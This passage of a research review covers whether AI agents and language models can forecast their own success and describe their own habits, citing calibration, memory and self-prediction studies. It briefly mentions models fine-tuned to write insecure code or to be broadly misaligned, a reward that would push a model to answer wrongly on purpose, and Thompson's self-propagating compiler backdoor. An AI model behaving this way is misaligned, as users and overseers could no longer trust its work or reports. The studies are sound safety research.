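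The researchers also asked for forecasts partway through. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, when its true success rate was 27%. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, so it became more pessimistic without getting better at spotting failures. Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite drift in Claude Sonnet models. The set-up may explain the difference, because here a separate agent judged the work, and that agent's prompt mentioned signs of confusion.

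### Asking an agent to look for bugs

Telling the forecasting agent to look for bugs reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

When agents are overconfident, lowering their forecasts tends to improve calibration, even if they find no bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far forecasts fell for working and faulty code. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 percentage points for working code and 12 for faulty code, so the instruction had made it more pessimistic about both. Statistically rescaling its ordinary forecasts reduced calibration error to 0.01 without any search for bugs.

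The instruction to look for problems may have helped the other two models find real faults. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points for working code and 18 for faulty code, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, although chance could explain the larger drop for faulty code in both models. In one example, a reviewer without the instruction gave a small, faulty change that added a field to a search an 85% chance of working. A reviewer with the instruction gave it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would leave the field out of the results.

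### Rewarding accurate forecasts

These experiments changed only the prompt. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) instead trained an agent's weights to improve its forecasts. The agent used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At each step, it chose an action and stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed.

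The reward for each forecast came from a proper scoring rule, a scoring method under which a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Hathidara used the Brier rule, which gives a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true probability is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

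Only the last term depends on c, and the reward is highest when c = p. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, stating 0.5 earns 0.75 and stating 0 earns 0.80. Some reasonable-looking rules reward inaccurate estimates more than accurate ones. With a reward of 1 − |c − Y|, stating 0.2 earns 0.68 on average and stating 0 earns 0.80, so the agent would learn to state probabilities that are too extreme.

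In each of 120 rounds of training, the agent attempted four tasks six times each. The reward depended on both task success and the accuracy of the agent's forecasts. In the four versions Hathidara tried, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but the agent still succeeded at about 20% of its attempts. Training that rewarded only the correct format for stating a probability left calibration error at 0.43.

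Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. The average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Successful attempts were short, so they made up only 5.7% of all steps, and an agent that always stated 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error. The agent also got better at ranking steps from successful attempts above steps from failed ones. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of those steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

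The details of the reward matter for calibration. One version of the reward added a bonus of 0.4c(1 − c), where c is the forecast, to keep forecasts away from 0 and 1. With this bonus, an attempt with a 20% chance of success earns the most reward on average when the forecast is about 0.29, so the reward is no longer proper. That may be one reason this version ended with a calibration error of 0.115. The two versions that instead rewarded differences between forecasts ended at about 0.05.

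An agent can rank attempts well overall without being able to tell which attempts at the same task succeeded. Suppose it attempts an easy task six times and succeeds five times, then attempts a hard task six times and succeeds once. If it gives a success probability of 0.83 for every attempt at the easy task and 0.17 for every attempt at the hard one, its overall AUROC is 0.83. But its AUROC is 0.5 if we compare only attempts at the same task, because it gives every attempt at a given task the same probability.

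Hathidara found roughly this pattern. Before training, the agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test. After training, its first-step forecasts had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, before it had seen the result of any action. Its ability to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task did not detectably improve. However, that comparison could only include tasks where the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. There were at most 20 of these per version, so it could easily have missed a small gain. In another text-based simulation, TextWorld, the agent got better at this during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

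A self-model of abilities mainly needs to capture how the agent's ability differs between tasks, so this training improved the more relevant kind of forecast. An agent deciding whether to abandon an attempt would also need to know how that attempt was going. The TextWorld result came from a separate round of training, so it is still unclear whether an agent that learns its limits in one environment would know them in another.

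### Do written notes become more accurate?

An agent can also record what it learns as text, without changing its weights. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) review several such systems in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, including Reflexion, which stores an agent's criticism of its own attempts, and ExpeL, which draws lessons from comparing successes with failures. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that storing self-criticism raised the share of programming problems solved to 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without it.

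Better results show that an agent's notes about itself are useful, but the notes may still be wrong. "I often forget to handle empty lists" may improve an agent's code even if the agent rarely forgets. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models judge their own abilities correctly. In the study, 18 models answered questions from 20 academic subjects, in sessions of 50 questions. Simulated users responded to each answer, sometimes accepting a wrong one or giving no clear verdict. Each model then read the record of a session and estimated its accuracy in each subject.

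Fifteen of the 18 models estimated their accuracy less well after reading the record than without it. GPT-5.5's average error rose only from 14 to 16 percentage points, but Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 11 to 43. The three models that improved had started with poor estimates. Without a record, DeepSeek-V4-Pro understated its accuracy by 68 points on average, so not every model overestimates itself. After reading the record, its average error was still 59 points.

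Missing feedback did more harm than false feedback. When the researchers counted the positive and negative responses across all of a model's sessions, the average error was 15 points. Correcting the false responses reduced it to 11, and filling in the missing ones removed it. Some models also struggled to do the counting. Given a complete and correct record, GPT-5.5 was off by about 1 point and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by 16.5. But all 18 models repeated the accuracy figures exactly when the researchers supplied them. Ordinary software can calculate these figures, so an agent doesn't need to work them out from its own history.

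More detailed notes are not necessarily better. With 50 questions spread over 20 subjects, a session has only two or three questions per subject, so even an accurate summary of it may be a poor guide to the model's long-run ability. In a separate test, Yin and colleagues used results from four questions per subject to predict results on the next four. Separate figures for each subject beat a single overall average in only two of six set-ups. This is unsurprising, because if a model's true accuracy in a subject is 90%, an estimate from four questions is typically off by about 15 points, and real differences between subjects can easily be smaller than that.

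Notes can also get worse as an agent rewrites them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied notes about how to solve tasks, using 33 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had each solved at least once in ten tries without notes. They had the model write lessons from the correct solutions and keep updating those lessons. After one pass through the puzzles, the model could solve 22 of them within ten tries each, and after ten passes, 20. Its average accuracy on a single try fell from 58.5% to 38.5%.

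Giving agents full control of their notes did not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues let coding agents inspect, revise and delete their notes over 400 steps. All four models improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68%, below its score without notes.

On a smaller set of puzzles, writing the lessons from all the solutions at once preserved perfect accuracy, while updating them after each puzzle reduced it to about half. The problem was therefore not the underlying experience. Keeping the original records often worked as well as turning them into lessons. Zhang and colleagues found that models grouped unrelated experiences together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied and drew broad rules from narrow sets of examples.

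Notes about the agent itself could go wrong in the same ways. "I failed a geometry problem whose diagram was missing" might become "I am bad at geometry". If the agent then declined geometry problems, it would get no feedback to correct the note. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* warns that such errors reinforce themselves and do more damage the longer an agent runs.

One remedy is to keep the evidence with the conclusion. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) presents WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to the records it came from so that an agent can check it. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* proposes going further by basing claims about ability on benchmark and task results and updating them only when there is traceable evidence. But although WikiTrace keeps the full record of each run, the only feedback it receives is whether the run succeeded,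 so its diagnosis of a failure may be wrong. If it blames the agent's geometry skills when the real cause was the missing diagram, the note will be wrong even though it links to a real failure.

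## Does training a model on records of its behaviour teach it about itself?

Fine-tuning a language model on records of its own behaviour can teach it to predict simple features of its answers, sometimes better than another model trained on the same records can. It has been much less effective at teaching models how they tend to behave across many situations. The training also changes the model's behaviour, so a model can learn what the records show and still be wrong about how it behaves now.

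### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers. For example, a model might see the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and have to name the second character of the response it would give. If it would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Models also had to predict whether their response would be an even number or would favour gaining wealth. They had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers checked each prediction against the model's response to the original prompt in a separate conversation.

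Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. Before this training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could improve this much just by learning patterns in the records, which any other model could learn too. To test for privileged access, the researchers trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour.

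| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

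Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model simulates itself by computing internally how it would respond and then reporting the requested feature of that response. Llama can start the same computation it would use to finish the sentence, whereas GPT-4o has to guess how Llama would finish it. Self-simulation could also explain why the models learned more than the records contained. The records listed only each model's most likely answer, but in one test the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. With cross-training, the gap was still 21.3.

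The researchers then changed the behaviour of a trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the answers were to questions about GPT-4o itself, but the fine-tuning also changed how it responded to other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised the record of its past behaviour should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

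The method failed on longer responses. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. Self-simulation would explain this, because a network can't work through a whole story before producing its first word. The training also brought no consistent improvement on other tests of self-knowledge, except on one task very similar to those in training. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know how a model would respond can run the prompt.

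### When another model predicts just as well

Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% it would get by guessing. But GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found the same with a much wider range of behaviour. They built a system that looks for unexpected answers, edits the prompt and measures whether the answers change. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one of 30. The researchers trained models to predict whether such an edit would greatly change how often they themselves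 showed a particular behaviour.

Training improved these predictions, including on conversations from a new source and questions with planted hints, which the training data did not contain. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, did about as well as the trained models.

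*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports the opposite. For all three kinds of explanation it tested, a model trained to explain its own internal processing did better than other models trained to explain that same processing, even when the others were more capable. The type of question might explain some of this disagreement, but Karvonen and colleagues note that the 2025 study also found an advantage for questions about planted hints, where Binder and colleagues had found none. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It also cites a study in which models' grammar judgments tracked their own word probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

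A self-model can be accurate without privileged access. If Gemma learns from a record of its behaviour that parameter names mislead it, it has learned something true about itself, even though another model could have learned the same thing. But the developer could get equally good predictions by training a different model on the record, without changing Gemma's behaviour.

### Habits that nobody described to the model

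Models can also describe habits that they learned only from examples. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices and then asked them how they make decisions. The models called themselves risk-seeking, although they had not been trained on any such description.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied this risk-taking habit and two others from the same research: writing insecure code, and getting a user to say a particular word without the model saying it first. After fine-tuning, the models described the habit correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code. For the word habit, the figure was 66% when the target was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

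Very little had to change inside the models. The researchers trained only a small add-on of the simplest possible kind, attached to a single layer. They also got nearly the same answers from an untuned model by adding one fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity.

Such a simple mechanism might make a self-description correct without any self-knowledge. A vector that pushes a model towards risk could change its choices and also make it more likely to answer "risk" to any question about preferences. The generic-subject control would help test this, because if the tuned model also described AI agents in general as risk-seeking, its answer about itself would be weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, so the models had probably not acquired a general ability to examine their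 own habits.

A study by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes, is harder to explain in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, such as weighting price three times as heavily as size. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved their reports. General knowledge of AI assistants would not have helped, because the weights were random.

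A model's self-description can also shift when fine-tuning changes its behaviour, and shift back when further fine-tuning reverses the change. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data that made them broadly misbehave, then on data that reversed this. The misbehaving models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired models did. The ratings therefore moved in the right direction, but to be accurate they would also have to match how often the models caused harm.

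### Training on measured rates

Blandfort and Pawar found in their main study that untrained models' self-reports were mostly generic. They also tested whether fine-tuning could teach models their dispositions. They measured how four models answered yes-or-no questions from 151 categories of behaviour. "Yes" affirms the behaviour in some questions, and "no" affirms it in others. The acquiescence gap is how much more often a model affirms the behaviour in the first kind of question than in the second. If a model endorses taking risks in 70% of questions where "yes" affirms it and 50% of those where "no" does, its gap is 0.2. These gaps barely correlate between models, so knowing how AI assistants usually behave does little to help predict a particular model's gaps.

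They built three sets of training data from each model's own behaviour.

- The rate set shows a few example questions and asks how many out of 100 like them the model would answer with "yes". The correct response is the measured figure, such as 83.
- The residual set asks how many more or fewer times the model would answer "yes" than a typical model. A correct response might be −17.
- The property set follows Binder and colleagues. It contains 30,000 examples, each asking about a feature of the model's answer to one prompt, such as its second word.

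In one round of refitting, the researchers measured the original model's behaviour, fine-tuned the model on that record and then measured its behaviour again. The second measurement is necessary because the training can also change the behaviour (behavioural drift). Suppose a model answers "yes" to 60% of certain questions and learns to report 60%, but the training also raises its actual rate to 75%. Its report matches the record but is 15 percentage points below its current rate.

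The table shows results for the rate set on 40 categories left out of training. The models are listed in order of drift, which is the size of the change in the gaps. The last three columns are correlations between predicted and measured gaps. A perfect predictor would score about 0.98.

| Model | Drift | Before training | After training, scored on the training record | After training, scored on new behaviour |
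|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 |

All four models became better at predicting which categories would have larger gaps. But these scores are correlations, so even Llama's 0.934 would be compatible with overstating every gap by the same amount. Llama's drift of 0.269 was also large enough to turn a gap of 0.2 into about 0.47 or −0.07.

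### Did accuracy depend on drift?

Blandfort and Pawar's results don't support their conclusion that the less a model's behaviour drifts, the closer its self-predictions come to the training record. DeepSeek's behaviour drifted least, but its self-predictions matched the record worst, while Qwen's behaviour drifted more than twice as much and its self-predictions matched best. DeepSeek may have learned less, since it also started from by far the lowest score.

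The difference between a model's two scores after training does grow with drift, from 0.006 for DeepSeek and 0.007 for Gemma to 0.098 for Qwen and 0.198 for Llama. This is almost bound to happen, because if a model's behaviour hardly changes, both scores are based on comparing its predictions with nearly the same numbers. Low drift therefore makes the old record a good substitute for a new measurement, but it doesn't mean the model has learned the record well.

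The tuned Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour (0.934) much better than its old behaviour (0.736), though Blandfort and Pawar also write that it partly describes the model it used to be. The 0.934 may be too low, because the researchers used a smaller sample to remeasure Llama. The predictions could also match the old behaviour just because the old and new behaviours are similar. If the two correlate at 0.79, predictions that track only the new behaviour would still match the old at about 0.934 × 0.79 = 0.74. The remark fits Qwen better, since Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour.

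Llama predicted its new behaviour surprisingly well, given that it was trained only on records of its old behaviour. It might have some access to what it now does, as GPT-4o seemed to after Binder and colleagues changed its behaviour. Learning to state certain rates might instead have moved Llama's behaviour towards the rates it stated, including any it got wrong. Training Llama on deliberately false rates would help separate these explanations. If its behaviour moved towards the false rates, the description would be influencing the behaviour.

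Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, so nobody knows whether repeated rounds would converge. In a second round, they would fine-tune the original Llama on a record of the tuned Llama's behaviour. If this kind of training shifts behaviour by the same amount whatever figures the record contains, the second-round model would behave like the first-round model, and the record it was trained on would describe it correctly. If the shift depends on the figures, convergence depends on how strongly behaviour responds to them, which one round isn't enough to measure.

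A developer could also try to reduce the drift itself. Karvonen and colleagues examine KL regularisation, which penalises a model during training for moving away from its original outputs.

### One answer or a general tendency

Training on the property set taught models to predict their individual answers but not their general behaviour. The table compares these abilities before and after training. Its last two columns give the average correlation between predicted and measured rates on selected behavioural benchmarks, first when the model saw only a description of each situation and then when it saw the exact questions. The Qwen model here is smaller than the one in the previous experiment.

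| Model | Accuracy on single answers | Behaviour rates, from a description | Behaviour rates, from the exact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation. When a model reads a question, its internal activity already contains information about how it will answer, so training only has to teach the model to report that information. But this activity need not contain information about how the model answers hundreds of other questions. If it doesn't, training could only teach the model to associate a type of question with a figure, as it might learn any other fact, and this association would not help with new types.

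One proposed experiment would test whether models have trouble combining many predictions. Researchers could ask a model to predict its answer to each question in a set separately, average those predictions, and compare the average with the model's estimate when it sees the whole set at once. If models do have this trouble, the average should be more accurate.

Training on rates taught a different but equally narrow skill. After training on the rate set, all four models in that experiment gave better self-reports on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of demographic bias in decisions. Part of the improvement came from Llama, Gemma and Qwen behaving more like other models after training, which also improved a forecast based only on other models' behaviour. Subtracting the forecast's improvement reduced Gemma's gain in correlation from 0.408 to 0.289 and Llama's from 0.218 to 0.092. DeepSeek's behaviour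 became less typical, so the same subtraction increased its gain from 0.040 to 0.135. The adjusted gain is therefore only a rough measure of self-knowledge.

The benefit did not carry over reliably to other benchmarks. On sycophancy, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports fell from −0.11 to −0.34. When Gemma saw the exact questions, its average correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.48. Its scores improved on all four benchmarks, although Blandfort and Pawar attribute the rise to a single one, which accounts for just over half of the total gain. The same kind of training lowered Llama's average from 0.47 to 0.34. Training on the residual set was no more consistent, increasing the remaining gain on DiscrimEval to 0.403 for Gemma but leaving DeepSeek slightly worse.

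### Learning which answers one knows

A model can also train on records of what it gets right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of self-knowledge with a direct question about a fact and a meta question about whether the model knows it. The two questions appear in separate conversations so that the model can't base its claim to know the fact on an answer it has just written. Cognizant AI Lab's post about the research, *Training Metacognition in Language Models with Evolution Strategies* (2026), gives the example of a model that names New York as the capital of the United States and separately claims to know the capital.

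Counting how often the two responses agree can be misleading. A model that answers 90% of the direct questions correctly can reach 90% agreement by always claiming to know. Park and colleagues therefore use a measure called type-2 d′:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claims to know, F is the same share for incorrectly answered questions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If the model claims knowledge equally often in both cases, d′ is 0.

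Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement of the three commercial models tested, at 90.7%, but the lowest d′, at 0.68. It claimed to know the answer to 96% of the questions. GPT 5.2 had a d′ of 0.94. Its results imply that it claimed to know the answer to about 95% of the questions it got right and 77% of those it got wrong.

Park and colleagues trained smaller models with an evolution strategy. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each copy on both questions and moved the weights towards those of the copies that scored best. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for a correct claim about whether it knew the answer. Rewarding only the claims would have encouraged a model to answer wrongly on purpose and then truthfully report that it didn't know.

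Qwen2.5 3B's results imply that training raised the share of questions it claimed to know from 23% to 71% among those it got right, and from 15% to 31% among those it got wrong. Its d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, and the other four models ended with a d′ between 0.89 and 0.94. The improvement also appeared in a format the training hadn't used, in which a model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. Qwen2.5 3B responded appropriately to 78% of these questions, up from 60%.

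The models might have learned that obscure questions are hard for any model, rather than learned to consult their own knowledge, and d′ doesn't rule this out. Park and colleagues tried to exclude reliance on familiar topics by teaching Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about fictional events. They then trained it, using only real facts, to judge its own knowledge. Its d′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

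That result is weaker than it looks, because the d′ of 0.65 seems to rest on very few claims of knowledge. After the training, the model answered 48.91% of the fictional questions incorrectly, and its claims about whether it knew the answer were right for 48.97%. Since these figures are almost equal and d′ is positive, the model must have denied knowing nearly all the answers, although it got about half of them right.

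Cross-training can test whether a model's knowledge of what it knows is specific to it. Binder and colleagues cite one such study of older models, with mixed but generally positive results. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites more recent evidence against a special advantage, in which predictors trained on several models' past answers forecast correctness about as well as probes that read one model's internal activity.

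Park and colleagues tested models only on short factual questions, which a model either can or can't answer from memory. An agent also needs to know whether it can complete a task, which depends on a series of steps whose results it may not be able to predict. The researchers leave that kind of self-knowledge to future work.

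## When is agreement with oneself evidence of truth?

Agreement among an agent's self-reports adds evidence only to the extent that the reports would have disagreed if they were false. Five people who each measure the same table would probably get different lengths if they made mistakes, so their agreement is fairly good evidence. An agent that reads five answers from the same file would give the same answer each time even if the file were wrong, so the agreement adds no evidence.

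### What contradictions prove

If an agent says that it can read images and then says that it can't, at least one answer is wrong, provided that both describe the same system under the same conditions. If a fraction d of N pairs of answers are contradictory, then at least dN of the 2N answers are wrong, because each contradictory pair contains at least one wrong answer. The error rate is therefore at least d/2. For example, if an agent contradicts itself in 30 of 100 pairs, at least 30 of its 200 answers, or 15%, are wrong.

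For yes-or-no questions we can be more exact. A contradictory pair then contains exactly one wrong answer, so

error rate = d/2 + b,

where b is the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong. With 10 contradictory pairs out of 100 and 20 in which both answers are wrong, the error rate is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. Someone who sees only the answers can count the 10 contradictions, but the 20 doubly wrong pairs look just like the pairs in which both answers are right. Removing the contradictions doesn't settle the matter either. If the agent made every pair agree, its error rate would fall to 20% if it always kept the right answer and rise to 30% if it always kept the wrong one.

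Probabilities work in the same way. If an agent puts its chance of success at 0.8 and its chance of failure at 0.5, the two figures add up to 1.3 instead of 1, so their errors must add up to at least 0.3. Figures of 0.8 and 0.2 would pass this test even if the agent never succeeded.

People can also be perfectly consistent but inaccurate. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked five annotators to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were right on the test set, where guessing would have scored 50%.

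### Counting reports that may share a source

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5 and each report about it is right with probability r = 0.7, whether the claim is true or false. If n independent reports all affirm the claim, the chance of this result is rⁿ if the claim is true and (1 − r)ⁿ if it is false. With an even prior, Bayes' rule gives

P(true) = rⁿ / (rⁿ + (1 − r)ⁿ).

For five reports, that is 0.168/(0.168 + 0.0024) = 0.986.

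Now suppose all five reports come from one stored description, which is right with probability 0.7. The agent reads it five times and gives the same answer each time. The chance that all five reports affirm the claim is 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, so the probability that the claim is true stays at 0.70.

Often we don't know which case we are in. If c is the prior chance that the reports share a single description,

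P(true) = (cr + (1 − c)rⁿ) / (c + (1 − c)(rⁿ + (1 − r)ⁿ)).

The last column of the table uses c = 0.5.

| Agreeing reports | Independent | One stored description | Even chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 20 | above 0.9999 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last column, more agreement eventually makes the claim less probable. Five independent reports of this quality would all agree only 17% of the time, while five readings of one description always agree. Five agreeing reports therefore raise the chance of a shared source from 50% to 85%. Even a small initial chance of a shared source matters when there are many reports. With c = 0.01, the claim's probability is only 0.72 after twenty unanimous reports.

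Repeated answers from a language model lie between the two extremes. Asking again averages out the randomness in each answer, but it doesn't remove errors caused by the weights or the prompt, which stay the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for the accuracy of a majority vote, which assumes that each answer is independently right with a probability above one half. If a model answers every question correctly 70% of the time, a vote among five answers is right 84% of the time, and accuracy approaches 100% as votes are added. Another model might always answer the same 70% of the questions correctly and always give the same wrong answer to each of the others. Its average accuracy is also 70%, but voting doesn't improve it.

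### Can coherence justify anything by itself?

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis considered a similar case, in which several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story. He argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable even if none of the witnesses should be believed on their own.

Detail matters because detailed false stories can differ in many ways. Suppose there are eleven equally likely suspects, one of them guilty. Each witness names the guilty one with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks an innocent one at random, so each innocent suspect is named with probability 0.07. A single accusation is right with probability 0.3, but if two witnesses name the same person, the probability of guilt is 0.3²/(0.3² + 10 × 0.07²) = 0.65, and if three do, it is 0.89. By the same reasoning, agreement on a figure between 0 and 100 can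 be stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no answer, which can be wrong in only one way.

Lewis thought that each witness needed some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He held that enough agreement among independent witnesses could justify belief in their story even if none had any credibility at the start. BonJour was then defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, but he later gave it up.

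Michael Huemer objected in *Probability and Coherence Justification* (1997) that agreement among witnesses is no evidence if each witness's testimony is worthless on its own. If every witness picks one of eleven suspects at random, the suspect they all name has a 1/11 probability of being guilty, however many witnesses agree.

Huemer later argued, in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), that coherentists can reject some of the assumptions behind such results, such as the assumption that we know how reliable the witnesses are. Say there is a 1/11 chance that they all tell the truth and a 10/11 chance that they all name innocent people at random. A single accusation is still worthless, since it is right 1 time in 11. But liars who choose at random would seldom agree, so if two witnesses name the same person, the probability of guilt rises to 1/2, and with three it rises to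 10/11. If the liars had chosen a name together, the probability would stay at 1/11.

*Bayesian Epistemology* (Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, 2003) and *Against Coherence* (Erik Olsson, 2005) prove that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable.

An example with three claims shows the difficulty. Let a₀ be the prior probability that all three are true, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. Let x be the chance that a source affirms a false claim divided by the chance that it affirms a true one. If three sources each affirm one claim, the probability that all the claims are true is

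a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Result if x = 0.1 | Result if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Set B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Set B ends up more probable than set A when the sources are good, but less probable when they are poor. A measure of coherence is supposed to depend on how the claims relate to one another, not on who reports them, so whichever set it ranks higher, that ranking will be wrong for some sources.

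One reply is that other things aren't equal here, because the claims in set B had an average prior probability of 0.47, compared with 0.30 in set A. In *On the Alleged Impossibility of Coherence* (2007), Wouter Meijs and Igor Douven set out several ways for coherentists to avoid the impossibility results. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that coherence can rank some pairs of sets but not all.

Both sides of this dispute grant that the witnesses are independent. If an agent consults a single self-model several times, its reports are not independent, so even BonJour's early defence of coherence would not cover them.

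### Programs that reproduce themselves

Software developers face a version of this problem too. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, is often written in the language it translates. Its developers can then use it to compile its own source code, and they treat success as a milestone.

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, did something similar with a coding agent.

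1. A language model wrote a 926-word specification for a coding agent. It covered the agent's interface, its constraints and the cycle in which it calls tools and reads the results.
2. Claude Code, an existing coding agent, received the specification and wrote a working agent as a single Python file.
3. The new agent received the same specification and the same instruction, and wrote another agent.

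Monperrus checked both programs by hand against the specification and found that both satisfied it. He calls the agent a fixed point of its own implementation procedure. This fixed point concerns what the agent builds and doesn't establish that the specification describes a good agent, or even a safe one. If the specification let the agent delete files without asking, each generation could pass the check and still delete files. Monperrus warns that errors in the specification propagate to every generation. The agent also didn't reproduce the language model it accesses over the internet, which does most of its work.

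Ken Thompson made the general point about compilers in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Someone can alter a compiler so that it inserts a hidden flaw into certain programs and inserts the same alteration into every new copy of itself that it compiles. Each new compiler then carries the alteration even if its source code is clean, and recompiling it will never reveal the problem.

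Comparison with an independent compiler can reveal a hidden flaw in a compiler. In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), David Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source code again. If compilation is deterministic and the suspect compiler was really built from that source code, the final program should match it bit for bit, so a mismatch means that something is wrong. A match is strong evidence against a hidden flaw because two unrelated compilers are unlikely to contain the same one.

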